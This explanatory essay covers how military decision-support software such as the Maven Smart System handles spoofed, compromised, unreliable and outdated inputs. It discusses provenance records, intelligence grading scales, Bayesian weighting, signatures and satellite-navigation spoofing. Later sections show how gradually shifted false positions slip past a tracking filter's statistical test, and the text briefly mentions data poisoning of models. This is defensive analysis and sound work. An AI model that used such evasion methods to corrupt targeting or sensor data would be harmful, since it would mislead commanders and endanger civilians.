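# Military AI for intelligence and logistics planning: handling false, unreliable and late information

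## What the systems do and what they assume about their inputs

A military decision-support system is software that gathers information about a battlefield, presents it to commanders and their staffs, and recommends actions. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such programs to the 1970s, when developers relied heavily on elaborate decision trees. Developers now train much of the software on data instead. Current systems pick out vehicles in drone video, merge the results with radar tracks, intercepted messages, human reports and supply records, and propose targets, routes and deliveries.

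An enemy has good reason to falsify the data these systems use. Many inputs are also wrong without enemy interference, such as when a partner's informant guesses or a storehouse moves and nobody updates its entry. Public information about the Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform, is detailed enough to trace an observation from the camera to the order and see where a bad input could enter.

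### From a camera to an order

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone footage automatically. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main industrial partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes Project Maven, which includes the image-recognition models, from the Maven Smart System, the platform on which staff see the models' results alongside other information. News stories often conflate the two. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, told the broadcaster Democracy Now! in *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and other companies make the recognition models.

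A feed is a continuing stream of data from one sensor, agency, partner or supplier. The Maven installation at US Central Command (the headquarters for the Middle East) drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to a count by Manson that CSIS repeats. People in the industry told CSIS the number has grown a good deal since.

If one of those feeds is drone video of a supply depot, a computer-vision model might find a shape in a frame, classify it as a truck and draw a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen. The label is a guess, sometimes a rough one. Manson recounts that an object can be as small as three pixels, and that Microsoft gave up on finer classes early on and labelled only people and vehicles. According to Pentagon figures in a 2024 Bloomberg report, cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather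 or poor visibility, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. The models have had two more years of work, so the gap may well be smaller now. An analyst can confirm or reject the label, and CSIS describes that check as quick.

The detection then appears on a shared map, with coordinates and a marking as friend or foe. Manson calls the map "Google Earth for war". This stage is known as fusion, which means combining several feeds into one estimate of what is where and what it is doing. In practice, people use the word for two different operations. In one, radar, video and intercepts appear as separate layers on the same map, and an analyst interprets them. In the other, a program combines them into a single result, perhaps with a confidence figure. CSIS describes a map that brings the sources together but does not say how Maven weighs one source against another, so it is hard to tell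 from outside how much of the weighing the software does.

Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes the next step, in which a component called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes a weapon and a platform to deliver it for each target. A user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, chooses one and orders the strike from the same screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that after an attack, the system can go through damage assessments and produce a new list of targets within minutes. A wrong damage assessment therefore becomes an input to the next list.

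Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. This was slow, but each transfer gave a person one more chance to notice that something looked wrong. An integrated system needs another way to make that check.

Most of the published evidence on Maven concerns speed, and none of the figures here measures how often the targets were right. Stanley credited the system with helping the US military strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). CSIS notes that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps with a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part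 of Project Maven, claims that the system can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. If a cell of 20 had to check them all, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation. The two figures come from different settings, and nobody claims that a cell works at that rate all day. But in 72 seconds a person could compare a yellow box with a picture, and would have far too little time to find out who last inspected the building.

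### What the language models do and what people decide

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, work on top of the map. CSIS lists tools that let users ask questions about uploaded documents, set up assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and build small functions without writing code. A former chief technology officer of the project told Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. Anonymous sources told the BBC that analysts organise satellite imagery and drone footage in Maven, then feed the data to language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline). They said officials also used the technology for one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. The reader of such a brief is several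 steps away from the footage and may have no way to tell how old it was.

Until this year, the model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the company's limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a spokesperson told MeriTalk in October 2026 that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google and SpaceX among the companies that agreed in May to supply AI tools for classified networks. It is not clear which of their models has taken over which of Claude's jobs in Maven. Anything testers learned about how Claude handled forged or contradictory reports may not apply to its replacement.

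Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, accept that a human formally authorises the use of force, but they object that the software has already shaped the choice by the time the human sees it. They add that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, doesn't cover software that recommends targets.

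The objection is strong, at least for bad inputs. An officer can question any site on a ranked list, but nothing prompts him to ask about one that a false report kept off it.

### Who uses such systems

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 people use Maven, up from about 50,000 in January. Manson spoke of more than 25,000 accounts at the end of March, so the two are probably counting different things. Every US regional command has Maven.

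NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025, and allied armies use it through the alliance's command structure, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026), which cites Politico Europe. Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir* describes Ukrainian forces using Maven and other Palantir software to help intercept Russian attack drones. Poland followed on 27 November 2026 with a five-year contract worth about $300 million. Every service branch is to get access, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. The same article lists European competitors such as Clarity, from Germany's Helsing, and HexaForce, from France's Thales. Defence authorities in Denmark, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden already use Palantir software, though Fakti.bg's *Poland signs $300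 million deal with Palantir* reports that not all of them run Maven. The Dutch army wants a European alternative by 2028.

The BBC reports that some US allies also use Maven to share intelligence with the US. This means one country's finished estimate can become raw input for another.

### Live feeds, stored records and one's own supplies

Maven's map shows live feeds and stored database entries together. A drone feed shows what is in front of the camera at that moment. The database holds entries that someone made earlier, such as the outline of a base or the location of a hospital. Tom's Hardware mentions blue outlines that mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, and these are accurate only if the entries behind them are.

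Staff can usually see when a live feed stops, but they can't tell a database entry that nobody has checked for ten years from one checked this morning unless the screen shows when each was last checked. Military Times reports that former military officials blamed such stale data, which people had compiled and fed to Maven, for the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

Records of one's own forces and supplies differ from intelligence on an enemy, who hides his ammunition. A quartermaster has no wish to hide anything but may log a delivery three days late, and a planner who doubts a stock figure can telephone the depot and ask for a count. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is adding logistics, readiness, supply-chain and budget data to Maven, partly because the war with Iran showed the need to plan against a 90-day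 picture of munitions stocks. Two weeks later, in the talk that Harper covers, Stanley conceded that the department is not good at integrating its supply data back to procurement and earlier. Own-force records already affect targeting, because a program that ranks strike options by distance and fuel will rank them wrongly if it has the wrong position or fuel state for an aircraft.

### Four ways an input goes wrong

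Rosen and Anderson-Samways list spoofed sensor data, corrupt data and outdated data among the things that can introduce errors directly into a decision to use force. These cases can be divided further. For example, the depot discussed earlier might be empty while the system holds a report that troops occupy it.

A report may rest on a false signal. Spoofing means sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as genuine. For example, the enemy may transmit radio traffic that imitates a busy unit, and a receiver that is working properly will record that traffic accurately.

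The enemy may also control a genuine account, device or radio link, known as a compromised channel. Messages then arrive from the right handset with the right credentials, but the enemy chooses their content.

A source can be unreliable without any enemy involvement, as with an informant who repeats rumours or an image model that mistakes tarpaulins for trucks. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence, according to a general cited by Military Times. He attributed the errors to training on the wrong data.

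The last possibility is that the report was true but is now out of date. Troops occupied the depot in March, a competent observer reported it, and the troops left in June. Checking the sender and the observer's record turns up nothing wrong.

A defence against one of these faults can fail to address the others. Proof that a message came from a particular device helps against an impostor, but not once the enemy has the device. A better observer doesn't make an old report current. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also list data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data from which a model learns, which harms the model before the drone takes off.

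### Bayes' rule and the clean-input assumption

How far should one report move a commander's estimate? Bayes' rule answers this, and it is simplest in odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

$$\text{odds after the report} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the report is if its claim is true than if it is false.

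Suppose analysts think the depot is 10% likely to be occupied. A feed reports "occupied" 80% of the time when the depot is occupied and 10% of the time when it is empty. The likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8, so an "occupied" report moves the odds from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 8/17, or 47%. The probability stays below half despite the feed's 80% hit rate because most such depots are empty. Among 100 of them, the 10 occupied depots would produce 8 correct reports on average, and the 90 empty ones would produce 9 false reports.

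There may also be a 20% chance that an enemy controls the feed and sends "occupied" regardless of the facts. The probability of receiving an "occupied" report is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84 if the depot is occupied and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28 if it is empty. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 3, the odds become 3:9, and the report raises the probability that the depot is occupied only to 25%.

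The first calculation makes the clean-input assumption, which is that inputs contain only the ordinary errors the system was designed for, with no deception, compromise or unnoticed ageing. Its arithmetic is correct, but it has no term for the possibility that someone other than the supposed source is writing the reports. Whether Maven's software has such a term is not public.

It would be natural to treat a suspect feed as a slightly worse sensor and mark it down accordingly. That works for one report and fails for two. Imagine a feed that nobody has tampered with but whose hit rate drops to 30% in bad weather, while its false alarms stay at 10%. Its likelihood ratio is also 3. A second "occupied" report then separates the cases, if the ordinary errors in the two reports are independent and an enemy who controls the feed controls it both times:

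| Feed | Likelihood ratio of one report | Probability after one report | Probability after two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, good weather | 8 | 47% | 88% |
| Clean, bad weather | 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 20% chance of enemy control | 3 | 25% | 28% |

Repeated reporting corrects ordinary error but does almost nothing about a compromised feed. In the last row, the reports mostly count as evidence about the feed. A single "occupied" raises the chance that the enemy controls the feed from 20% to about 60%, because a clean feed would seldom send that message about a depot that is probably empty. A program that assumed clean input would have put the chance that the depot was occupied at 88%.

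Better hardware does not remove this limit. If the sensor had no misses and no false alarms but the chance of enemy control stayed at 20%, the likelihood ratio would be 1/0.2, or 5. The probability after one report would then be 36%, still below the 47% that the mediocre sensor gave when its feed was fully trusted. A 5% chance of enemy control has a smaller effect, but it still lowers that 47% to 38%. This enemy never sends "empty", so an "empty" report can only come from a clean feed and deserves its full weight.

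The rule is hard to apply this way to real systems for two reasons. First, a likelihood ratio requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Testers can measure both, but a single accuracy figure, such as the 60% for Maven's image recognition, doesn't give them separately. Second, the 20% is harder to measure, because an enemy who controls a channel chooses when to use it and will probably leave it alone during tests. Analysts have to estimate that number case by case, based on which device or account sent the report, who handled it on the way, and when. They can do this only if the database kept those details.

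## Recording where a report came from and how far to trust it

To judge a report about the depot, an analyst needs its provenance, the record of where the data came from, when, and what people or software have done to it since. A usable record has at least seven entries.

| Entry | Example for the depot | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Informant 12, through a partner agency | Whether a second report comes from the same man |
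| Collection method | Watched the gate from the road | Whether he saw the troops or heard about them |
| Event time | 3 March, 14:00 | How old the observation is |
| Arrival time | 9 March, 08:30 | What the commander could have known on 8 March |
| Later edits | 10 March: an analyst changed "about 100 men" to "a company" | Whether the wording is still the informant's |
| Source grade | C3 | How far an evaluator trusted the source and the claim |
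| Stated confidence | "Certain" | How sure the informant was |

The informant's confidence and the report's grade need separate entries because they come from different people. The informant says how confident he is, and he may be certain and wrong. An evaluator grades the report afterwards. Software can be overconfident too, as the Air Force's experimental targeting program was.

### The letter and the number

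C3 is a rating on a scale that British naval intelligence devised in the Second World War and that NATO still uses. The letter rates the source and the number rates the information. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains to estimate the probability of a reported event from only one of the two ratings. The table lists the labels used at the time and the captains' average answers.

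| Source | Average | Information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 86% | 1: confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B: usually reliable | 73% | 2: probably true | 79% |
| C: fairly reliable | 57% | 3: possibly true | 61% |
| D: not usually reliable | 36% | 4: doubtfully true | 38% |
| E: unreliable | 18% | 5: improbable | 21% |
| F: cannot be judged | none | 6: cannot be judged | none |

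The Army manual told officers to rate the source and the claim separately. The letter is based mainly on the source's past record, and the number on how probable the claim is given everything else the officer knows. A report can therefore be rated A5 if a trusted informant brings improbable news, or E1 if a known liar repeats something that other people have confirmed. The lowest ratings are E and 5. F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for a judgement, so a new informant starts at F however good he may be.

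Samet points out that the top number, 1, has a weakness because a few sources may confirm one another by reporting the same highly improbable item. If they all heard it from one person, rating the item 1 is double counting, because it treats reports with the same origin as independent confirmation. An evaluator can catch this only if the origin entries lead back to that person.

### How officers use the two ratings

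Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) examined the grades that officers gave to reports in an Army field exercise. According to Samet, fewer than half of the reports had any grade. Of the graded reports, 87% had a matching letter and number (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and B2 alone made up 74%.

The officers evidently let one rating influence the other. A habit of writing B2 would produce many matches even if they chose the letter and the number independently, but not this many. If the choices were independent and B2 made up 74% of the grades, at most 76% of the pairs could match.

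An officer who knows nothing else about a claim can reasonably base its credibility number on the source's reliability letter, because the source's record is the best guide available to whether the claim is true. But the number then repeats the letter, and software that treats them as two pieces of evidence will count the source's record twice.

In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course chose a different letter from the school's answer about 15% of the time and a different number 49% of the time. A flow chart that led them through the decision did not help.

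Samet's own experiment examined how officers read grades that someone else had assigned. The officers were captains near the end of an intelligence course, and they did the same written exercises twice, two weeks apart. In one exercise they compared a report predicting an attack on camp X with another predicting an attack on camp Y, knowing that only one camp would be hit. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number. Across 100 such pairs, the captains favored the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. When they assigned probabilities to combinations of letter and number, E1 averaged about 75% and A5 only 38%.

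Samet also asked the captains to guess a report's missing number from its letter, and its missing letter from its number. Ten captains answered as if the two ratings were unrelated, as the manual implied. The other 27 expected B to go with 2 and C with 3.

The captains largely agreed on how to rank the combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between pairs of captains. But they disagreed about what the words meant, and "fairly reliable" meant 40% to one captain and 80% to another. Samet had already excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions because some of their answers were incoherent, so the whole class probably disagreed more than these figures show.

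The number may not outweigh the letter in every setting. Decades later, 74 Canadian and British analysts judged codes without the reports themselves. They rated E1 as somewhat more likely than A5 to be accurate, but rated A3 and C1 about equally likely. When asked which report was more trustworthy, they favoured the one with the better letter.

Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that such scales hide an evaluator's subjective judgement instead of guiding it. They would replace all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines suited to the context, though their paper is a critique and doesn't test the guidelines. The captains' answers support their criticism, but flexible guidelines would make automated fusion harder, because a program can sort a million records by letter and number far more easily than it can compare a million paragraphs.

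### The US directives

US intelligence agencies already rely heavily on prose to record where information came from and how far to trust it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees these agencies. Its Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add an endnote wherever a judgement depends on a source. The endnote identifies the originator and the date of issue, and should lead to the most original source that has the information in usable form. It comes with a short description of the source, which can cover possible deception, the source's access and motives, and whether the information is still current.

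Compared with the seven entries above, the directive is weakest on time. It requires analysts to say when the information dates from only if that differs significantly from the publication date, and it does not require them to record when the information arrived. It is stricter about edits, requiring analysts to mark and explain any substantial change to a description taken from an intelligence report.

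In a crisis or an urgent military operation, agencies may issue an intelligence product without full sourcing and reissue it with full sourcing within 30 days. In a campaign as fast as the US strikes on Iran, sourcing added on day 30 would come too late for most targeting decisions.

Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, governs how analysts express uncertainty. It gives each likelihood term a fixed range, so "likely" means 55–80% and "unlikely" means 20–45%. Confidence is separate and concerns the evidence behind the estimate. ODNI forbids putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. An analyst could write that the depot is likely occupied, then add in the next sentence that she has low confidence because the estimate rests on one informant. The directive sets no numerical ranges for confidence levels or descriptions of sources, so readers can still disagree about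 those words as widely as Samet's captains did.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* lists both directives with January 2015 dates, two years before Project Maven began. Federal News Network reports that an ODNI standard signed in December 2024 covers citations of commercial data and AI output, including output from classification models. Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to keep data traceable from an AI system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". It also requires them to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data, with exceptions for operations and security. These rules bind the intelligence agencies, but it is unclear how far they apply to a military headquarters that uses Maven to choose targets.

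### Turning a grade into a likelihood ratio

A program that applies Bayes' rule needs a likelihood ratio, which neither a rating such as C3 nor a written paragraph provides. A conversion table could provide one by assigning a ratio to each letter.

Suppose that 73% of a source's past reports proved true, which is the captains' average for a B. The odds that his reports were true are 73 to 27, or 2.7. But those odds depend partly on how often such claims were true anyway, so the analyst has to divide that out:

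$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\text{odds that his past reports were true}}{\text{odds that such claims were true before he reported}}$$

The ratio is 2.7 if the claims were true half the time anyway, and about 24 if they were true only 10% of the time. The same B rating could stand for either ratio. For a depot with a 10% chance of being occupied, a ratio of 2.7 raises the probability to 23%, and a ratio of 24 raises it to 73%.

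The number is even less suitable, because an evaluator who writes "2" has already taken other reports into account. A program that multiplies the odds by a ratio derived from the number will count those reports again.

A fixed conversion also fails when a source knows one subject better than another. Imagine an informant who works in a rail yard. He is excellent on train arrivals and poor at telling armoured units from other units. Suppose he has reported on both subjects equally often, and that each new claim starts at 10%:

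| Subject | Reports it when true | Reports it when false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after his report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train has arrived | 90% | 5% | 18 | 67% |
| Unit is armoured | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Both subjects pooled | 75% | 22.5% | 3.3 | 27% |

A single reliability letter based on an informant's pooled record would lead a program to give far too little weight to his reports on trains and too much to his reports on tanks. Samet suggested keeping separate reliability ratings for different kinds of information from the same frequently used source, but this leaves fewer past cases for each rating. If an informant was right in four of his five past reports on a subject, his long-run accuracy on it could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

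Samet proposed that evaluators replace the letter and number with a single probability that the report is true, while agencies kept each source's record separately. Brown and Shuford (1973), in *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence*, had noted that numerical probabilities can be scored. An agency can check whether about 70% of the reports rated 70% turn out to be true, but it cannot check a rating of "fairly reliable" this way. Samet expected serious difficulty getting evaluators to pass that test. A single probability also leads to double counting, as the number does, because the evaluator has already used the other evidence to set it. A fusion program would do better with the source's hit and false-alarm rates on the subject, plus a separate estimate of the chance that an enemy controls the channel.

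### What hashes, signatures and logs prove

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners including Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance, *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to track where data came from, use cryptographic hashes to check that it has not been altered, and use digital signatures to authenticate revisions to trusted data.

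A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one pixel of a drone image gives a different hash, and with a sound modern method nobody can feasibly make an altered image that has the original hash. If the drone stores a hash of each frame and an analyst later computes the same hash from the frame, the frame is unaltered, provided that an intruder could not have replaced the stored hash along with the image.

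A digital signature deals with that problem. The sender's device combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed this data and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer may not have been the key's rightful holder.

Suppose half of the 20% risk of enemy control in the earlier depot example came from impostors without the key and half from captured handsets. Valid signatures would rule out the impostors. An "occupied" report would then raise the probability of occupation from 10% to 31%, compared with 25% without signatures and 47% for a fully trusted feed.

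A lineage log records the steps between the original data and the finished product, including who or what performed each step, when, and with which input. Each entry can include a hash of the entry before it, so if someone rewrites an old entry, the hash stored in the next one no longer matches. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute all the hashes, so it helps to keep a copy elsewhere. The log also omits any step that nobody entered, such as an analyst retyping coordinates from one screen into another.

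These tools establish who sent the data and whether it has changed, but not whether it is true. A photograph of an inflatable decoy tank can carry a valid signature. The hash of the March entry for the depot will still match in October, because nobody has updated the entry since the troops left.

### How software loses a grade, and how to find the loss

The officer at the screen may see none of the seven entries, even if the database holds them all. If the software shows the depot report as a red symbol, the grade and date can appear beside it as text, but a crowded map has little room for text. Without that text, a C3 report looks the same as an A1. If another program reads only the symbol's position and type, it receives no grade.

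Combining the ratings into a single score makes the loss harder to notice. Suppose a programmer converts the letters A to E into 1 to 5 and averages the result with the number rating. A5, C3 and E1 all score 3, though Samet's captains gave them 38%, 60% and about 75%. These reports also need different follow-up. An officer with an A5 report should look for a second view of the surprising claim, while one with an E1 report should check whether the confirming sources are independent. If the programmer also turns F into 6, an untested source ranks below one known to be unreliable.

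US sourcing rules do not exempt visual products. ODNI holds them to the same standards as text, and Directive 206 counts databases and graphics as analytic products. However, the directive's sourcing requirements apply only to the types of product that agencies have designated.

An auditor can check for lost grades by tracing a random sample of map symbols back to the original reports. If 2% of the symbols have lost their grade, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Tracing backwards misses reports that never reached the map, so the auditor should also trace a sample of original reports forward.

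Some grades are stored in the database but have no effect on the result. An auditor can check for this by entering two test reports that are identical except for their grades, B2 and E4. If the symbol, the score and the place on the target list are the same for both, the software does not use the grade. The same test works for event time, using two reports that differ only in that field.

An auditor can withdraw a test report to check whether the links also work in the other direction, from a report to the products built on it. If a symbol stays on the map unchanged after its only source has been withdrawn, the link between them is broken. ODNI has had a policy on revised and recalled intelligence products since 2020, but staff can correct everything built on a recalled report only if they can find it all. ODNI also has a technical specification for recording source citations, partly so that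 collectors can see how often others use their data. Those citations could also help staff find the products that need correcting.

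## Detecting spoofed signals, compromised channels and planted documents

An analyst can use a complete provenance record to identify the device that sent a report, but not to determine whether a false signal fooled the device, an enemy was typing on it, or an enemy planted the document for her to find. To detect these deceptions, she has to test the report's content and compare it with other sources. Ship tracking offers the best public evidence on how well such checks work, because merchant ships broadcast their positions openly and outsiders can look for fakes.

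### How false positions reach the map

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. America's GPS, Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou all work this way. The signals are faint when they reach the ground. Jamming covers them with radio noise, so the receiver loses its position and the crew usually notices. A spoofed receiver shows a false position while appearing to work normally.

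Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, explains in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* that jamming and spoofing often occur together. A jammed receiver loses the real satellites, searches for new ones and locks on to the stronger fake signals. He estimates that two groundings and a collision caused by interference in 2025 cost close to $100 million.

The Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio broadcast that helps ships avoid collisions, repeats whatever position the ship's receiver supplies, including a false one. Because standard AIS messages have no digital signature, people can also invent a voyage for a ship that is somewhere else, without spoofing its receiver.

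Wired's *Phantom Warships Are Courting Chaos in Conflict Zones* (2021) reported false AIS positions since August 2020 for over 100 warships from at least 14 European countries, Russia and the US. One false track took an American warship through the Kerch Strait, which Russia had closed to foreign warships. Bjorn Bergman, who found the tracks, told NPR that a real transit would very likely have caused a major confrontation (KENW, 2021). Satellite images of the supposed positions of the British carrier Queen Elizabeth and her escorts showed only water. According to Engadget, all the false messages came through receivers on shore, while satellites picked up the ships' real positions. Analysts suspected Russia of faking the positions but could not prove it.

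Crews falsify their own positions too. Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that helped Bergman, found four tankers broadcasting elaborate false tracks that placed them in the western Black Sea in February 2023, when they were hundreds of miles away.

### The Gulf and the Baltic in 2025 and 2026

In most recent cases, receivers accepted false signals. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli strikes on Iran, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the Gulf region, according to the shipping-intelligence firm Windward. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) describes ships that seemed to be at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian soil. It also cites a rival firm, Lloyd's List Intelligence, which logged 1,735 events on 655 vessels from the start of the war to 3 March. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted fewer ships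 over a longer period, so the two firms must be using different rules for what to include.

The direction of change is more trustworthy than the totals. *GPS Jamming Explained* (Shukla, 2026) reports that Lloyd's saw daily incidents rise from 350 to 672 by 2 March, and that Windward's figure passed 1,650 ships on 7 March. In August, the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, the British office that collects reports from merchant ships, put interference below its March peak. In November, The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) still described continuous jamming that sometimes hit several hundred ships in a day. The problem began before the war. Port Technology's *GPS jamming disrupts hundreds of vessels in Strait of Hormuz* gives Windward's average for mid-June 2025 as 970 ships a day.

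Iran gets most of the blame for signal interference, but The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* reports that the United Arab Emirates and Qatar may also have been interfering, possibly to throw off satellite-guided weapons.

GPSPATRON and Gdynia Maritime University's *GNSS Interference Monitoring in the Baltic Sea* (2025) reports measurements from a detector on a research vessel in the Gulf of Gdańsk between June and October 2025. GPSPATRON makes such detectors, so it has an interest in the subject. From late June through July, the detector recorded just over four days of GPS spoofing, including nearly 30 hours within one 48-hour stretch. The transmitters forged GPS signals and jammed the other three satellite navigation networks, so receivers could not check the false GPS signals against them. Recorded spoofing declined in later months, but the vessel was also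 spending more time in port, where the signal was about 15 decibels weaker, or roughly a thirtieth of its power at sea.

Because a monitoring station on the Danish island of Bornholm is fixed, its counts are easier to compare. By August 2026 it had logged 30 cases of jamming and spoofing that year, compared with 16 in all of 2025 and 11 in 2024, according to Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026).

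In January, fourteen governments blamed Russia in an open letter, *The growing risks to maritime safety* (Coastal States of the Baltic Sea and the North Sea, 2026). Individual incidents are harder to attribute. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports two explanations for the wave over Stockholm that could both be right: a Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia, and an analyst thought the jamming came from a ship with its tracker off.

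Warships and armies both depend on satellites. Several German warships briefly lost GPS during an exercise in the Gulf of Gdańsk in April 2025, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Królewiec zgłusza sygnał GPS na wschodnim Bałtyku. Konsekwencje dla żeglugi*. The National reports that Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told a parliamentary hearing that 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space. A drone that miscalculates its own position will also report the wrong coordinates for whatever it sees.

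### Comparing a report with the predicted position

Some false positions are easy to catch because they imply an impossible speed. On 29 January 2026, a large container ship off Los Angeles appeared to exceed 100 knots. Other ships, aircraft and ground stations recorded trouble in the same hour, and officials named a GPS test as the likely cause (Haley and Goward, 2026, *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*).

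Subtler errors need a statistical test. A tracking program takes a ship's last position, course and speed and predicts where the ship should be now. It then measures the gap between the prediction and the new report, and compares that gap with the usual error:

$$d^2 = \frac{(\text{gap east})^2 + (\text{gap north})^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gap on each axis, and it has to cover the uncertainty in both the prediction and the report. If the errors on the two axes are independent and follow a bell curve, d² exceeds 9.21 for only 1% of honest reports. Statisticians call this a chi-squared test with two degrees of freedom. With a σ of 50 m, it works out as follows:

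| Distance from prediction | Score (d²) | Honest reports at least this far off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1 | 61% | Passes |
| 100 m | 4 | 14% | Passes |
| 150 m | 9 | 1.1% | Passes |
| 200 m | 16 | 0.03% | Rejected |

An enemy who shifts the reported position of a ship or truck by 100 m can therefore get the false position past the test. *Towards Resilient UAV* (2019), which applies the test to drones, says a pass means only that the defender has too little evidence to believe there is an attack. Tightening the threshold to the 90% level, 4.61, doesn't help much, because the 100 m report still passes and the program now rejects one genuine report in ten.

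False reports that shift gradually can move the program's estimate much more than 100 m from the truth, because the program updates that estimate after every report it accepts. Suppose it moves its estimate halfway towards each new report, and the false position shifts by another 50 m each time. Ignoring ordinary noise, the gap between each new report and the estimate grows from 50 m to 75 m to 88 m and levels off just below 100 m, so the program accepts every report. After 20 reports, the reported position is a kilometre from the truth, and the program's estimate is nearly as far off.

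Adding up the scores can expose this. Ten reports that each score 4 all pass individually, but their total of 40 exceeds 37.57, the 99% threshold for the sum of ten. *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment* (2019) uses a running total of this kind. The drawback is that detection takes longer. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) notes that one earlier method took 15 seconds to catch a drift of 5 metres per second, by which time the position was off by 75 metres. Another, which used cheap motion sensors, took three minutes.

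Even a filter built to detect spoofing can miss a forgery that is internally consistent. *Real-Time Rejection and Mitigation of Time Synchronization Attacks* (2018) tested a standard tracking filter and an anti-spoofing filter against false clock readings that agreed with one another, and neither detected the forgery. In such cases, defenders have to look for a side effect that the forger has trouble controlling. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025) describes a test that checks for changes in how fast the receiver's clock seems to drift, which is possible because a receiver calculates its clock error along with its position. This version of the test assumes a stationary receiver.

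A large jump is easy to detect, but a tracking program can still accept the false positions that follow it. In the Gulf of Gdańsk, one ship in port appeared to be more than 150 km away and then to drift in a smooth circle. With a σ of 50 m, the jump scores nine million. But many tracking programs drop a track after several reports fail the test and start a new one from the latest reports. The circle then looks like ordinary sailing, so the program has to keep a record of how the new track began.

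The test also rejects surprising but true reports. UKMTO describes ships in the Strait of Hormuz that aborted their transits or turned north after attacks. A program that assumed a steady course would have flagged these turns as suspicious, although a naval staff most needed to see them. Doubling σ to 100 m would allow for sharper turns, but the false report 200 m away would then score 4 and pass the test. I don't think any choice of σ avoids both errors, so a rejected report should be checked with another sensor.

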